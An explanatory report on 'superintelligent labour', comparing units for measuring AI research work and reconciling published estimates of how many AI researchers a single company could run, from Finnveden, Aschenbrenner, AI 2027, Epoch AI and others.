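# Superintelligent labour and the growth of an automated AI research workforce

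## What does "superintelligent labour" mean?

Superintelligent labour is cognitive work done by superintelligent AI systems and treated as an input to production, much as human labour is in economics. Cognitive work is roughly anything a person could do at a desk with a computer, from writing software to planning an experiment. The idea appears mainly in forecasts of AI development, including some in which millions of AI systems work as researchers on the next generation of AI.

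"Superintelligent labour" has no standard definition, and most people who write about the idea use a related term. For example, the economics paper *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses "artificial labour". Another, *AI and the Economy* (2026), uses "synthetic labor", which covers ordinary jobs for AI such as translation and document review. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, uses "digital workers" in its article *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. None of these terms implies anything about the quality of the work. A system that translates manuals tolerably well supplies artificial labour, but hardly anyone would call it superintelligent.

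### Labour as a flow

Economists describe production with a formula called the production function, whose inputs in the simplest case are capital (machines and buildings) and labour. Labour is a flow, meaning that it is measured over a period, for example in hours per week. Workers are a stock, which can be counted at a single moment. A laboratory whose hundred researchers each work eight hours gets 800 hours of labour on a working day and none on a public holiday, although its head count is the same on both days.

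For AI, the stock is the chips and a trained model to run on them. The flow depends on how many copies of the model the chips can run at once, how fast each copy works, and how many hours a day it runs. 80,000 Hours therefore uses hourly figures. In its example, a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human knowledge worker could earn $20 or even $200 an hour.

Calling AI "labour" is awkward because somebody owns it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* handles this by giving AI its own place in the production function, beside physical capital and human labour. Artificial labour performs tasks that would otherwise need human workers, so the model averages it with human labour, using weights that shift as automation advances. But firms can also reproduce, accumulate and own it, as they do capital. The income from an AI researcher's work therefore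 goes to its owner rather than to a worker, and the model counts savings out of such income as non-labour saving.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further, with AI takeover scenarios in which AI software replaces all human cognitive work in the production function. Because the software scales in proportion to computing power, the economy can grow as fast as its computers accumulate, at perhaps 20–30% a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most labour, the amount of AI a country can run will matter to its economic power much as its labour does today.

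### What makes it superintelligent

The usual reference for "superintelligent" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition requires both a large margin ("greatly") and breadth ("virtually all"), and a system can have one without the other. Chess programs have beaten the best players by a wide margin for years but can do nothing else. A system slightly better than the best specialist in every field would have the breadth but not the margin.

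Everyday usage is looser. In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that existing AI already qualifies because it combines human-like command of language and mathematics with the memory and speed that computers always had. Smith grants that its abilities are "jagged", with humans still better at some things, but replies that human abilities are also jagged compared with a chimpanzee's. That is a fair point about the word "intelligence", but it gives up most of Bostrom's breadth condition. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, stayed closer to Bostrom in 2026. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes his post that "superintelligence is arriving", meaning AI that could soon be "vastly outperforming the best humans" in nearly every field. Some forecasters also use the word for a single field, as the scenario *AI 2027*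 does with its "superintelligent AI researcher". From here on, this report uses "superintelligence" without a qualifier in Bostrom's sense.

### From one machine to a workforce

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the oldest form of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good guessed that the hardware would have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many operations going on at once. But his argument depends only on how intelligent the machine is, not on having a workforce of many machines.

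Many later writers kept the picture of a single mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler complained that studies of the subject had typically treated AI as a mind inside a rational, goal-directed agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed looking at how developers actually produce AI systems, and thinking of general intelligence as a comprehensive range of AI services.

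Forecasters came to describe AI in terms of labour because developers can copy software. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers. Producing the file takes an enormous amount of computing power, but a developer does that only once. Copying it costs next to nothing, so the only real expense of adding another worker is the chips it runs on. Each human researcher, by contrast, takes two or three decades to raise and educate.

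The best-known picture of an AI workforce is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer as a remote employee would and to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. The computers used to train the model could then run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

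Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and expanded on it, asking readers to imagine 50 million people, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner", who take ten cognitive actions for every one that the rest of the world takes. Together, those figures imply as many cognitive actions as 500 million people would take, before accounting for quality. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" across most fields might fall short of Bostrom's definition on both margin and breadth, but "much more capable than any" comes much closer to it.

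In *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (April 2026), the researcher Katja Grace calls AI "the industrialization of cognitive labor". Until recently nearly all useful thinking came from human brains, which made it expensive and slow to increase, and Grace compares the change to the move from gathering wild plants to farming them. Industrial cognitive labour could also become concentrated in a few hands. Human thinking is more widely spread because everyone is born with one brain's worth, and most people keep some of it for their own affairs, such as judging politicians or bargaining over pay.

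Grace then separates the labour from whoever supplies it. Human thinking always comes from a person with goals, but a machine tool can do cognitive work with no agenda and no ability to act independently. Developers are nonetheless building AI agents, which Grace calls "new guys", because an agent is worth more commercially than a tool that a human has to use. The term "labour" doesn't capture this distinction. An economist can add up hours of AI work without knowing whether tools or agents did it, and the total doesn't show what those agents want, which is half of what worries Grace.

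### More workers or better ones

Discussions of AI labour often conflate three very different situations. A company might have a huge number of AI workers, each about as good as a competent human professional. It might have systems far more capable than the best human, but only a handful of them, perhaps because each takes a vast amount of computing power to run. Or it might have many superintelligent systems.

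Suppose the company has a backlog of ten thousand software faults and one theoretical problem that every specialist who tried has failed to solve. A million human-level workers could probably clear the backlog in days. They might make no progress on the theoretical problem, because the answer may be beyond all of them, although some problems can be solved by searching through many attempts. A handful of superintelligent systems might solve the theoretical problem but leave most of the faults unfixed. The company would need a large superintelligent workforce to be confident of doing both.

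Strictly, then, "superintelligent labour" applies only where the individual systems are superintelligent, while a large number of human-level workers supplies AI labour in bulk. But 80,000 Hours allows that superintelligence could mean AIs about as clever as people that outperform them by thinking sixty times faster, copying themselves at will, and passing on to every copy what one of them learns. The article imagines a firm the size of Google in which the chief executive personally oversees every worker, and every worker is a copy of whoever is best at that job. It is hard to say whether such a firm would be a superintelligence, and the answer depends on what the firm can do that its members cannot.

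Developers can, to some extent, choose between more AI workers and smarter ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) extrapolates from the trends of early 2025, when the computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running a model of a given ability about tenfold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI workers at a fixed level of ability grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard 25 as an underestimate, because a developer could use the same gains to run fewer but smarter workers. As evidence that this might achieve more, they note that human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the exceptional ones are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. This evidence is suggestive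 at most, since part of a star scientist's measured output reflects reputation, funding and good collaborators.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord makes a related complaint about mathematical models of an intelligence explosion. He points out that several recent models assume AI that does research as well as a human and then let only its efficiency improve. Such models describe a growing quantity of human-level work, so "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name. Ord thinks they may still give a lower bound, because AI researchers could always make their successors smarter as well as more efficient.

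### AI that works on AI

Superintelligent labour could be used in medicine or law, but the forecasts that rely on it focus mostly on AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. An early example is the use of AI to find a faster way to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of the computation in running a neural network. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) distinguishes automating production, which would let machines replicate themselves, from automating R&D, which would let them improve themselves.

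Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. 80,000 Hours describes faster scenarios in which the decisive period lasts 3 to 12 months, and slower ones in which change accelerates over 5 to 20 years. Speed is separate from smoothness. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, notes in its teaching material that a fast takeoff could follow a predictable curve and a slow one could come in surprising jumps.

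Some of the improvement in AI comes from more and better chips. The rest comes from software progress, which means better algorithms, data and code on the same hardware. In early 2025, for example, MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard was falling to about a third of its previous level each year.

AI companies use computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute creates a model, as when a company runs tens of thousands of chips for months to produce its next flagship system. Inference compute runs an existing model, for instance when an AI researcher reads results and writes new code. Experiment compute tests ideas. If the AI researcher proposes a change to the training method, the company might train two small models, one with the change and one without, to see which does better. Coming up with the proposal uses inference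 compute and testing it uses experiment compute, even if both happen on the same chips.

All of these uses compete for the same chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that roughly half of compute now goes to training and half to inference, without counting experiments separately. Yet Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes AI companies as shorter of compute for experiments than of researchers. If that is right, a company that uses most of its chips to run AI researchers may get more ideas from them than it has the compute to test.

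Amodei compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, which also needs planes. Once the air force runs out of planes, more pilots do not help much. Amodei suggests asking how much extra intelligence adds to a given task and what else runs short when intelligence is plentiful. These limits might include data, the time that experiments take, and laws or habits that slow people down. Amodei expects them to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less over time, because intelligence can find ways around some of them.

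The argument from compute to takeoff is therefore a series of steps, each of which can be strong or weak independently of the others. The amount of inference compute, together with how much one AI researcher needs to run, determines the number of AI researchers. Ord gives the simplest formula, L = C × A, where L is AI labour, C is the compute available and A is the efficiency with which AI turns compute into work. Doubling either C or A doubles L. The next step is to convert the number of AI researchers into effective research labour, which is all the research work of humans and AI together, expressed as the number of human researchers who would achieve the same. This conversion has difficulties of its own. Effective research labour, along with experiment compute and whatever else is scarce, determines the speed of progress. Faster progress brings better AI sooner, and better AI needs less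 compute per researcher or does better research with the same amount. The AI workforce then becomes larger or more able, and the later steps repeat.

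## Is it a unit or a category?

"Superintelligent labour" is a category of labour defined by its quality, like "skilled labour", and the term doesn't specify an amount. A builder can hire skilled labour in units of hours, but "forty hours of superintelligent labour" is clear only once we define an hour. It could mean an hour of one copy's running time, an hour on one chip, or the work that would take a person an hour, and these amounts can differ by factors of thousands.

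Bostrom's definition supports this reading because it sets a standard of performance that a system either meets or doesn't. A company that doubles its chips can run twice as many copies of a system that meets the standard, but no copy becomes more superintelligent. The company could also replace a million human-level AI workers with a million superintelligent ones without changing its head count.

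### What to count

Anyone who wants to state an amount therefore needs a separate unit. Five are in common use, and they measure quite different things.

A researcher-year is the time one person spends on research in a year. It is the easiest unit to find data for because employers keep records of it, but it gives a new graduate the same weight as the best researcher in the field. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that show staff at leading AI companies growing two- to threefold a year, but these figures are a rough measure of researcher-years because they cover employees in general, many of whom do no research. An AI system has no comparable working year, so applying the unit to AI requires an exchange rate between its work and a person's.

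Human-equivalents make that exchange rate explicit by measuring how much AI work replaces one human worker at a stated task and standard. Without the task and standard, the figure means very little, because the same model might replace a hundred people at checking code and nobody at deciding which experiment to run. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* meets this condition by counting digital workers only on tasks that AI systems can already perform, but readers who see only the headline number can easily mistake it for a count of general replacements for people.

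Tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, are easy to count. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use them to estimate the size of an AI workforce. They equate a researcher-day with about 500,000 tokens but allow anything from 50,000 to 5 million, a hundredfold range. A token count also doesn't measure how much useful thinking the text contains. If a new model reaches the same answers in half as many tokens, the count halves even though the model has done the same work.

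Chip-hours measure the hardware in use. The newsletter post *Compute as People* estimates that an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, does an expert's hour of work in about half an hour, again only on tasks that models already solve. Chip-hours are a sensible unit for planning a data centre, but in Ord's formula L = C × A they measure only C, the compute, and not A, the efficiency with which AI turns compute into work. A chip-hour next year may do several times as much research as one today.

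Dollars have the advantage that buyers pay more for better work, so a price includes some judgement of quality. But David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a company that spends a million dollars a year on AI researchers gets 13 times as much from them in the second year, but its spending stays the same. Economists normally correct for this with a price index, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no ready-made index that fits AI R&D.

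### Speed, numbers and quality

How well any of these units works depends on what makes the labour superintelligent. Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and, according to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, performs vastly better overall than any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the book, compares the three forms to a baker who bakes a cake faster, bakes more cakes, or bakes better cakes.

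Bostrom explains quality by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a certain mental ability with people who lack it. Adding more chimpanzees wouldn't help them solve a crossword, because none of them can read the clues. He also argues that the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, because they are good at different tasks, but have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually produce the others. That may be right in the long run, but how much research a company gets done this year depends on direct reach.

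Speed and numbers convert into human-equivalents by simple arithmetic. If N copies each work at s times human speed for h hours a day, and each meets the standard of an ordinary researcher, then

researcher-days of work per day = N × s × h/8.

Ten thousand copies at 20 times human speed, running around the clock, would do 10,000 × 20 × 3 = 600,000 researcher-days of work each day. This conversion is only fairly good, because speed and numbers are not perfect substitutes. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, where someone working ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. The guide suggests that a fast system can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, except possibly where the group's members have different knowledge and approaches.

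Copies of one AI model may not have that advantage. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the copies' biases are highly correlated. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins could have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually.

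It is not obvious what number should represent quality in the formula. *Superintelligence 5* remarks that it is unclear how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a factor, especially as a system can be better in several ways. The number of ordinary researchers needed to match a brilliant one's results could serve as a weight, but it would vary by task. It might be three on some tasks and three hundred on others, and no finite weight would be large enough for a task that no number of ordinary researchers could do. A quality multiplier therefore depends on both the worker and the task, and a single figure for a worker is an average over a chosen mix of tasks.

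The collective form complicates the claim that "superintelligent labour" is purely a category, because in that case the amount of labour helps determine whether the category applies. Enough well-organised human-level workers might qualify together even if none qualifies alone. Still, "superintelligent" would describe how well the group performs, not how many workers it has or how much work it does.

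### Adding all research into one number

Economic growth models usually convert quality into quantity. The standard model of research, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, represents all research effort as one number, measured in "efficiency units". If a typical researcher counts as one unit and an unusually productive one as three, then 100 typical researchers and 10 unusually productive ones supply 130 units. The pace of progress depends on that total and on how advanced the technology already is, not on who supplied the units.

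Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that measuring research labour in a single unit implies that enough weak researchers could replace a much stronger one. Suppose Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, counts as 10,000 units and a first-year computer-science student as a tenth of a unit. Then 100,001 students would do better AI research than Radford. Changing the weights changes only the number of students needed, because enough students can exceed any finite total. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a much stronger one.

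Diminishing returns don't solve the model's problem. Many versions assume that doubling research effort less than doubles the speed of progress, but they apply this assumption to total effort, and the students' total is still larger than Radford's. One could fairly reply that some of the students would become excellent researchers in a few years, but that would be a change in the quality of the workforce, which efficiency units were supposed to make irrelevant.

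Tadepalli is surely right in the extreme case. Nobody has measured well how far the problem extends to less extreme cases, such as ten good researchers against one excellent one. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* argued that there may be 1,000 or 10,000 times as many composers today as in the great age of Vienna, but not 1,000 Mozarts. Another reader replied, about the similar case of science, that earlier generations had taken the easier discoveries. Both explanations fit the historical record, so we can't use it to work out how many ordinary people would match one exceptional person.

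The single number can also be too low. Chan and colleagues assume for their calculation that when AI becomes more capable rather than cheaper to run, the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, but they call this assumption potentially questionable. They note that if even a huge number of mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius, gains in capability would add more to research than the proportional rule implies. Efficiency units may therefore overstate what a company gains from more copies of a weak model and understate what it gains from a better one.

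Tadepalli's own solution is to divide research into tasks that an AI system either can or can't perform. He calls the share of tasks it can perform its capability, and its output per unit of compute on those tasks its efficiency. Extra copies add output only on tasks within the system's capability. If the students can't choose a research direction, another hundred thousand of them won't help with it.

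This repair is partial, as Tadepalli acknowledges. He still lets quality and cost trade off freely within a task, so an AI that does the task outstandingly counts the same as one that does it adequately and cheaply. That seems reasonable for routine code, since a company can run several cheap attempts and keep whichever passes the tests, but less reasonable for choosing a research direction, where ten adequate choices may be worth less than one inspired one. Tadepalli finds the assumption more acceptable for single tasks than for AI research as a whole, and I think that's right, provided the tasks are small enough to have a clear pass mark. But he also ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which leaves no obvious place for a short task that hardly anyone can do.

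There is a good case for keeping the single number anyway. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into one measure of R&D effort, assuming that all of them act on existing technology in the same way. This assumption lets them use the historical record of human research to estimate what AI research will do. Large AI research workforces are too new to have much of a record of their own.

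A single number is also easier to track. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort by averaging the growth of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. If half the budget goes on staff, whose numbers grow by 10%, and half on compute, which grows by 30%, effort grows by about 20%. They admit that the returns to intelligence and the differences between human and AI researchers are poorly understood. But they argue that a full theory of either is unnecessary if we can measure how much research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%. That argument seems sound for small changes from the present, but it is weaker for a workforce a thousand times larger, or one made up of systems unlike any that exist today.

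Parker Whitfill, an economist at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has suggested a formulation that keeps a single total but separates what goes into it. In comments on his research with Cheryl Wu, he writes effective labour as

L = Z(H, A·K_inf, A·K_train).

Here H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is inference compute, K_train is training compute, and A is software efficiency, which increases what a company can do with both kinds of compute. Inference compute determines how many AIs a company can run, and training compute determines how good they are. Z stands for whatever rule combines human researchers and the two kinds of compute into an amount of labour.

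The choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough inference compute to run 100,000 AI researchers. If each AI can fully replace a human, Z is simple addition and effective labour is 101,000. Whitfill also gives an example in which AI can do only a share of the tasks, and the two workforces are multiplied together, each raised to a power that reflects its share. If the tasks are split equally, effective labour is the square root of 1,000 × 100,000, or 10,000, which is about a tenth as much. Whitfill says he doesn't have a great idea of what Z looks like in general, and his work with Wu treats labour as homogeneous, with no differences in skill or speed.

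### Three workforces with the same label

Imagine three AI workforces that their owners all describe as "one million human-equivalents". The first has a million workers, each with the ability and speed of an average researcher. The second has 10,000 workers of average ability who work 100 times faster. The third has 1,000 brilliant workers who think at human speed. Each of these 1,000 can do as much routine work as 1,000 average researchers, for example by writing a program that does many similar jobs at once. If all three workforces keep an eight-hour day, each does as much routine work as a million average researchers, so the label is accurate for routine work.

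If each workforce now has ten million separate jobs that would each take an average researcher a day, all three complete a million jobs a day and finish in ten days. This matches the label, which measures this kind of work, but the match depends on having plenty of jobs. With only 10,000 jobs, the average workers would still need a full day, and 990,000 of them would have nothing to do. The fast workers would take one job each and finish in about five minutes.

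The workforces differ much more on a serial task. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps, each of which takes an average researcher a day and needs the result of the step before. The million average workers need 1,000 days, as long as one of them would need alone. A single fast worker needs ten days, if every step is only thinking and none has to wait for an experiment. We can't tell from the label how long the brilliant workers would take. They might see a route with 50 steps and finish in 50 days, or there might be no shorter route and they would take as long as the average workers. Trammell gives a more realistic example, doubling the productivity of a robot factory. Engineers have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds, and no number of them using today's tools could do it in ten minutes.

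The last case is a problem that only the best researchers can solve. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height, perhaps including some that people had missed, but can't reach the rest. A million robots of that height, or 10,000 fast ones, would clear the low branches sooner but reach no higher. The brilliant workers might solve the problem, but their label isn't evidence that they will, because they earned it on easier problems.

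Large numbers of workers can sometimes make up for a lack of ability. If each average worker has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the solution, and the attempts are independent, then a million attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among a million candidates, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check and hard for a proposed research direction. The attempts are also far from independent if the workers are copies of one model with the same blind spots.

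| Workforce | Ten million separate jobs | A chain of 1,000 steps | A problem only the best can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 average workers | 10 days | 1,000 days | Only by a lucky attempt |
| 10,000 workers at 100 times the speed | 10 days | 10 days | Only by a lucky attempt |
| 1,000 brilliant workers at human speed | 10 days | Up to 1,000 days, fewer if they find a shorter route | Possibly |

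*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes, without endorsing it, a more pessimistic scenario in which the easy discoveries are gone and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Each tenfold increase in their number would add the same fixed amount of work. A company could then truthfully claim to have a million von Neumanns and still gain little from them.

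### What a usable claim must state

The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) forecast that the effective "workforces" of the leading AI companies would grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Those numbers alone could describe any of the three workforces above, scaled down.

Turning such a number into an amount of research also requires knowing the workers' speed and daily hours, the standard they reach, the range of tasks on which they reach it, and how long the workforce runs. A usable claim might be that a company will run 200,000 copies of a model around the clock for 180 days, each at ten times human speed, writing and debugging training code to the standard of an average research engineer. That comes to six million researcher-days of work a day, or just over a billion in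 all. This total covers only writing and debugging training code, so none of it should be counted towards the company's supply of good research ideas.

Even a complete description of the workforce is not enough to predict its effect on a field. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that this effect depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. A description of the workforce can include the first two, but the bottlenecks depend on the research itself, so the same billion researcher-days could transform one field and barely advance another.

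## How many AI researchers could one company run?

Central estimates for a single leading AI company range from about 100,000 human-equivalents to 100 million. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about how much AI work it takes to replace a researcher's day, since estimates of how much text the chips can produce are much closer together. Even the lowest figure is about ten times the combined staff of the frontier AI companies, which Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI put at around 10,000 in October 2025, not all of them researchers.

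### Why the number is large

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Producing one token takes a few arithmetic operations per parameter. Training on one token takes about three times as many, because it also requires calculating how to adjust every parameter, and a training run covers trillions of tokens. If the company then runs the finished model on the same chips, it can produce text at a very high rate.

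Lukas Finnveden worked out that rate in a 2023 forum post, *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. Suppose a model has p parameters, the developer trains it on m tokens per parameter, and training lasts N seconds. The developer gets through m × p tokens, each of which costs as much as three tokens of ordinary running, so the same chips could generate

3mp/N tokens per second.

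Finnveden set m at 20, the ratio that DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study found makes the best use of a training budget. He then imagined a year-long training run on a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time, enough to train a model of about 11 trillion parameters. The formula gives 3 × 20 × 11 trillion ÷ 30 million seconds, or about 22 million tokens a second (23 million with his rounding). If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, the chips could run nearly 500,000 copies.

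Because p is in the numerator, bigger models mean more copies. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 100 times the training compute builds a model ten times as large and trains it on ten times as much data. Each copy needs ten times as much computing power, but the developer has 100 times as much hardware, so it can run ten times as many copies (Eth and Davidson, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the hardware behind a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies at about ten words a second each, rising to many millions within a few years. Another forum post, *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), put the figure at a million copies as soon as training ends.

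Finnveden concluded that, with so many tokens available, AI could overtake people in total research output while each token is still worth less than a second of a human researcher's thought. The first AI workforce to do more research than people might therefore consist of mediocre or narrowly specialised workers. He noted that this assumes numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence, an assumption that Tadepalli's example of the 100,001 students calls into question.

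Counting copies this way also assumes that a company would train an AI researcher on a large cluster of chips and then fill the same cluster with millions of copies. Inference Magazine finds this odd if the point is to keep improving the AI. The company would presumably want some of those chips to train the next model.

### Counting tokens

Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the chips that a company already uses to run models. They estimate that OpenAI alone could generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day, or ten trillion. Their exchange rate of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR compared models with human experts. The models wrote that many tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. So

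10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. Their hundredfold uncertainty about the exchange rate gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

This method follows the Epoch AI article by Denain, Ho and Sevilla, which contains several totals that are easy to confuse but all start from the same number of tokens. They estimated from press reports that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips, enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP a day (a FLOP is a single step of arithmetic). GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which implies roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures gave a consistent estimate of 20 trillion, based on about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as much again from other companies' software. Their median estimate was 19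 trillion.

The estimated number of workers depends on how tokens are converted into human labour. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens is equivalent to about 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is equal to a token of human thought, which the three authors doubted, so they also used METR's software tasks. On these, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens is equivalent to only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

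Their combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Seven million is close to the middle of the METR range, so the thinking-speed figure seems to have had little influence on it. The summary line under the article's title, however, refers to "tens of millions" of workers.

Epoch AI may have written that line for an earlier version of the calculation. It fits a simple geometric average of the two approaches, which would be about 25 million.

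### Counting brains

An older method, which Epoch AI includes for comparison, divides the company's computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. A common estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so 10²⁵ FLOP a day is enough for about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million, which again suggests that the factor comes from an earlier draft.

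Some of the remaining gap comes from a difference in working hours. The token method counts an eight-hour day, while the brain method counts all 24 hours. Counting only eight hours of brain time triples the brain method's answer to about 350,000, which is a twentieth of 7 million.

The rest of the gap arises because GPT-5 uses little computation for work it can do. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a human brain does as much computation in eight hours as GPT-5 does for 50 to 290 million tokens, whereas GPT-5 typically used 8 million or fewer on a day's worth of METR's tasks. It is hard to know whether the same would hold for research that no model can yet do. The figure for the brain is also very uncertain, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

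### Two earlier forecasts

The figure of 100 million comes from *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He expected companies to have the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips by 2027, each costing about $1 an hour. A dollar bought 33,000 GPT-4 Turbo tokens, so 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. Aschenbrenner assumed that people think at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. That gives nearly 200 million human-equivalents working day and night, and he halved the number to leave chips for experiments. He also assumed that efficiency gains would offset the cost of larger models, so that tokens from the best model would cost about the same in 2027 as in 2024.

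The scenario *AI 2027* (2025) has a much smaller headcount of 200,000 copies in March 2027, but equates them with 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. If the copies run around the clock rather than eight hours a day, they do 50,000 × 30 × 3 = 4.5 million coder-days of work a day. Because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns, algorithmic progress in the scenario is still only four times as fast as it would be without the copies.

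Romeo Dean (2025) sets out the calculations behind the scenario in a supplement, *Compute Forecast*. Dean expects the leading company to use 6% of its compute to run AI researchers. In early 2027 that would be enough for about 300,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model, each producing 230 tokens a second.

Dean's supplement also shows that the number of copies is partly a choice. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and one reading can serve many copies at once. Dean considers 1,000 of the specialised chips that he expects companies to have by 2027. A company could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second if it filled every chip with as many copies as its memory allows. It could instead run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second if it spread each running model over ten chips and gave it only ten copies to serve. Each copy would be 30 times as fast,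 but total output would fall by more than 90%. Aschenbrenner uses a rule from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt under which less output is lost. It lets a company exchange k³ copies for one copy that is k² times as fast. With k = 5, the company gives up 125 copies for one that does the work of 25.

The estimates look much more alike when they all use Chan and colleagues' exchange rate:

| Estimate | Published figure | Tokens a day | Researchers at 500,000 tokens a day |
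|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden | 500,000 copies | 2 trillion | 4 million |
| Aschenbrenner, for 2027 | 100 million human-equivalents | 12 trillion | 24 million |
| Dean, for early 2027 | 300,000 copies | 6 trillion | 12 million |
| Epoch AI | 7 million workers | 19 trillion | 38 million |
| Chan and colleagues | 20 million researchers | 10 trillion | 20 million |

The published figures differ by a factor of more than 300, but those in the last column differ by a factor of less than ten. The comparison is rough, since a token from GPT-4 Turbo is worth less than one from the model Dean imagines, but it suggests that better information about chips would do little to narrow the range. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* identifies the more important unknown, the number of tokens per unit of useful work, and calls it poorly measured.

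### What a research day might cost

Eight hours of AI work on a benchmark is probably a poor guide to a day of real research. Eth and Davidson cite evidence from METR that AI systems could beat experts at some AI research tasks when given two hours, but that the experts did better when both had longer. So the models that wrote 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours did not necessarily achieve what an expert achieves in a day. Benchmark tasks are also self-contained, while a researcher in the middle of a project draws on months of earlier work.

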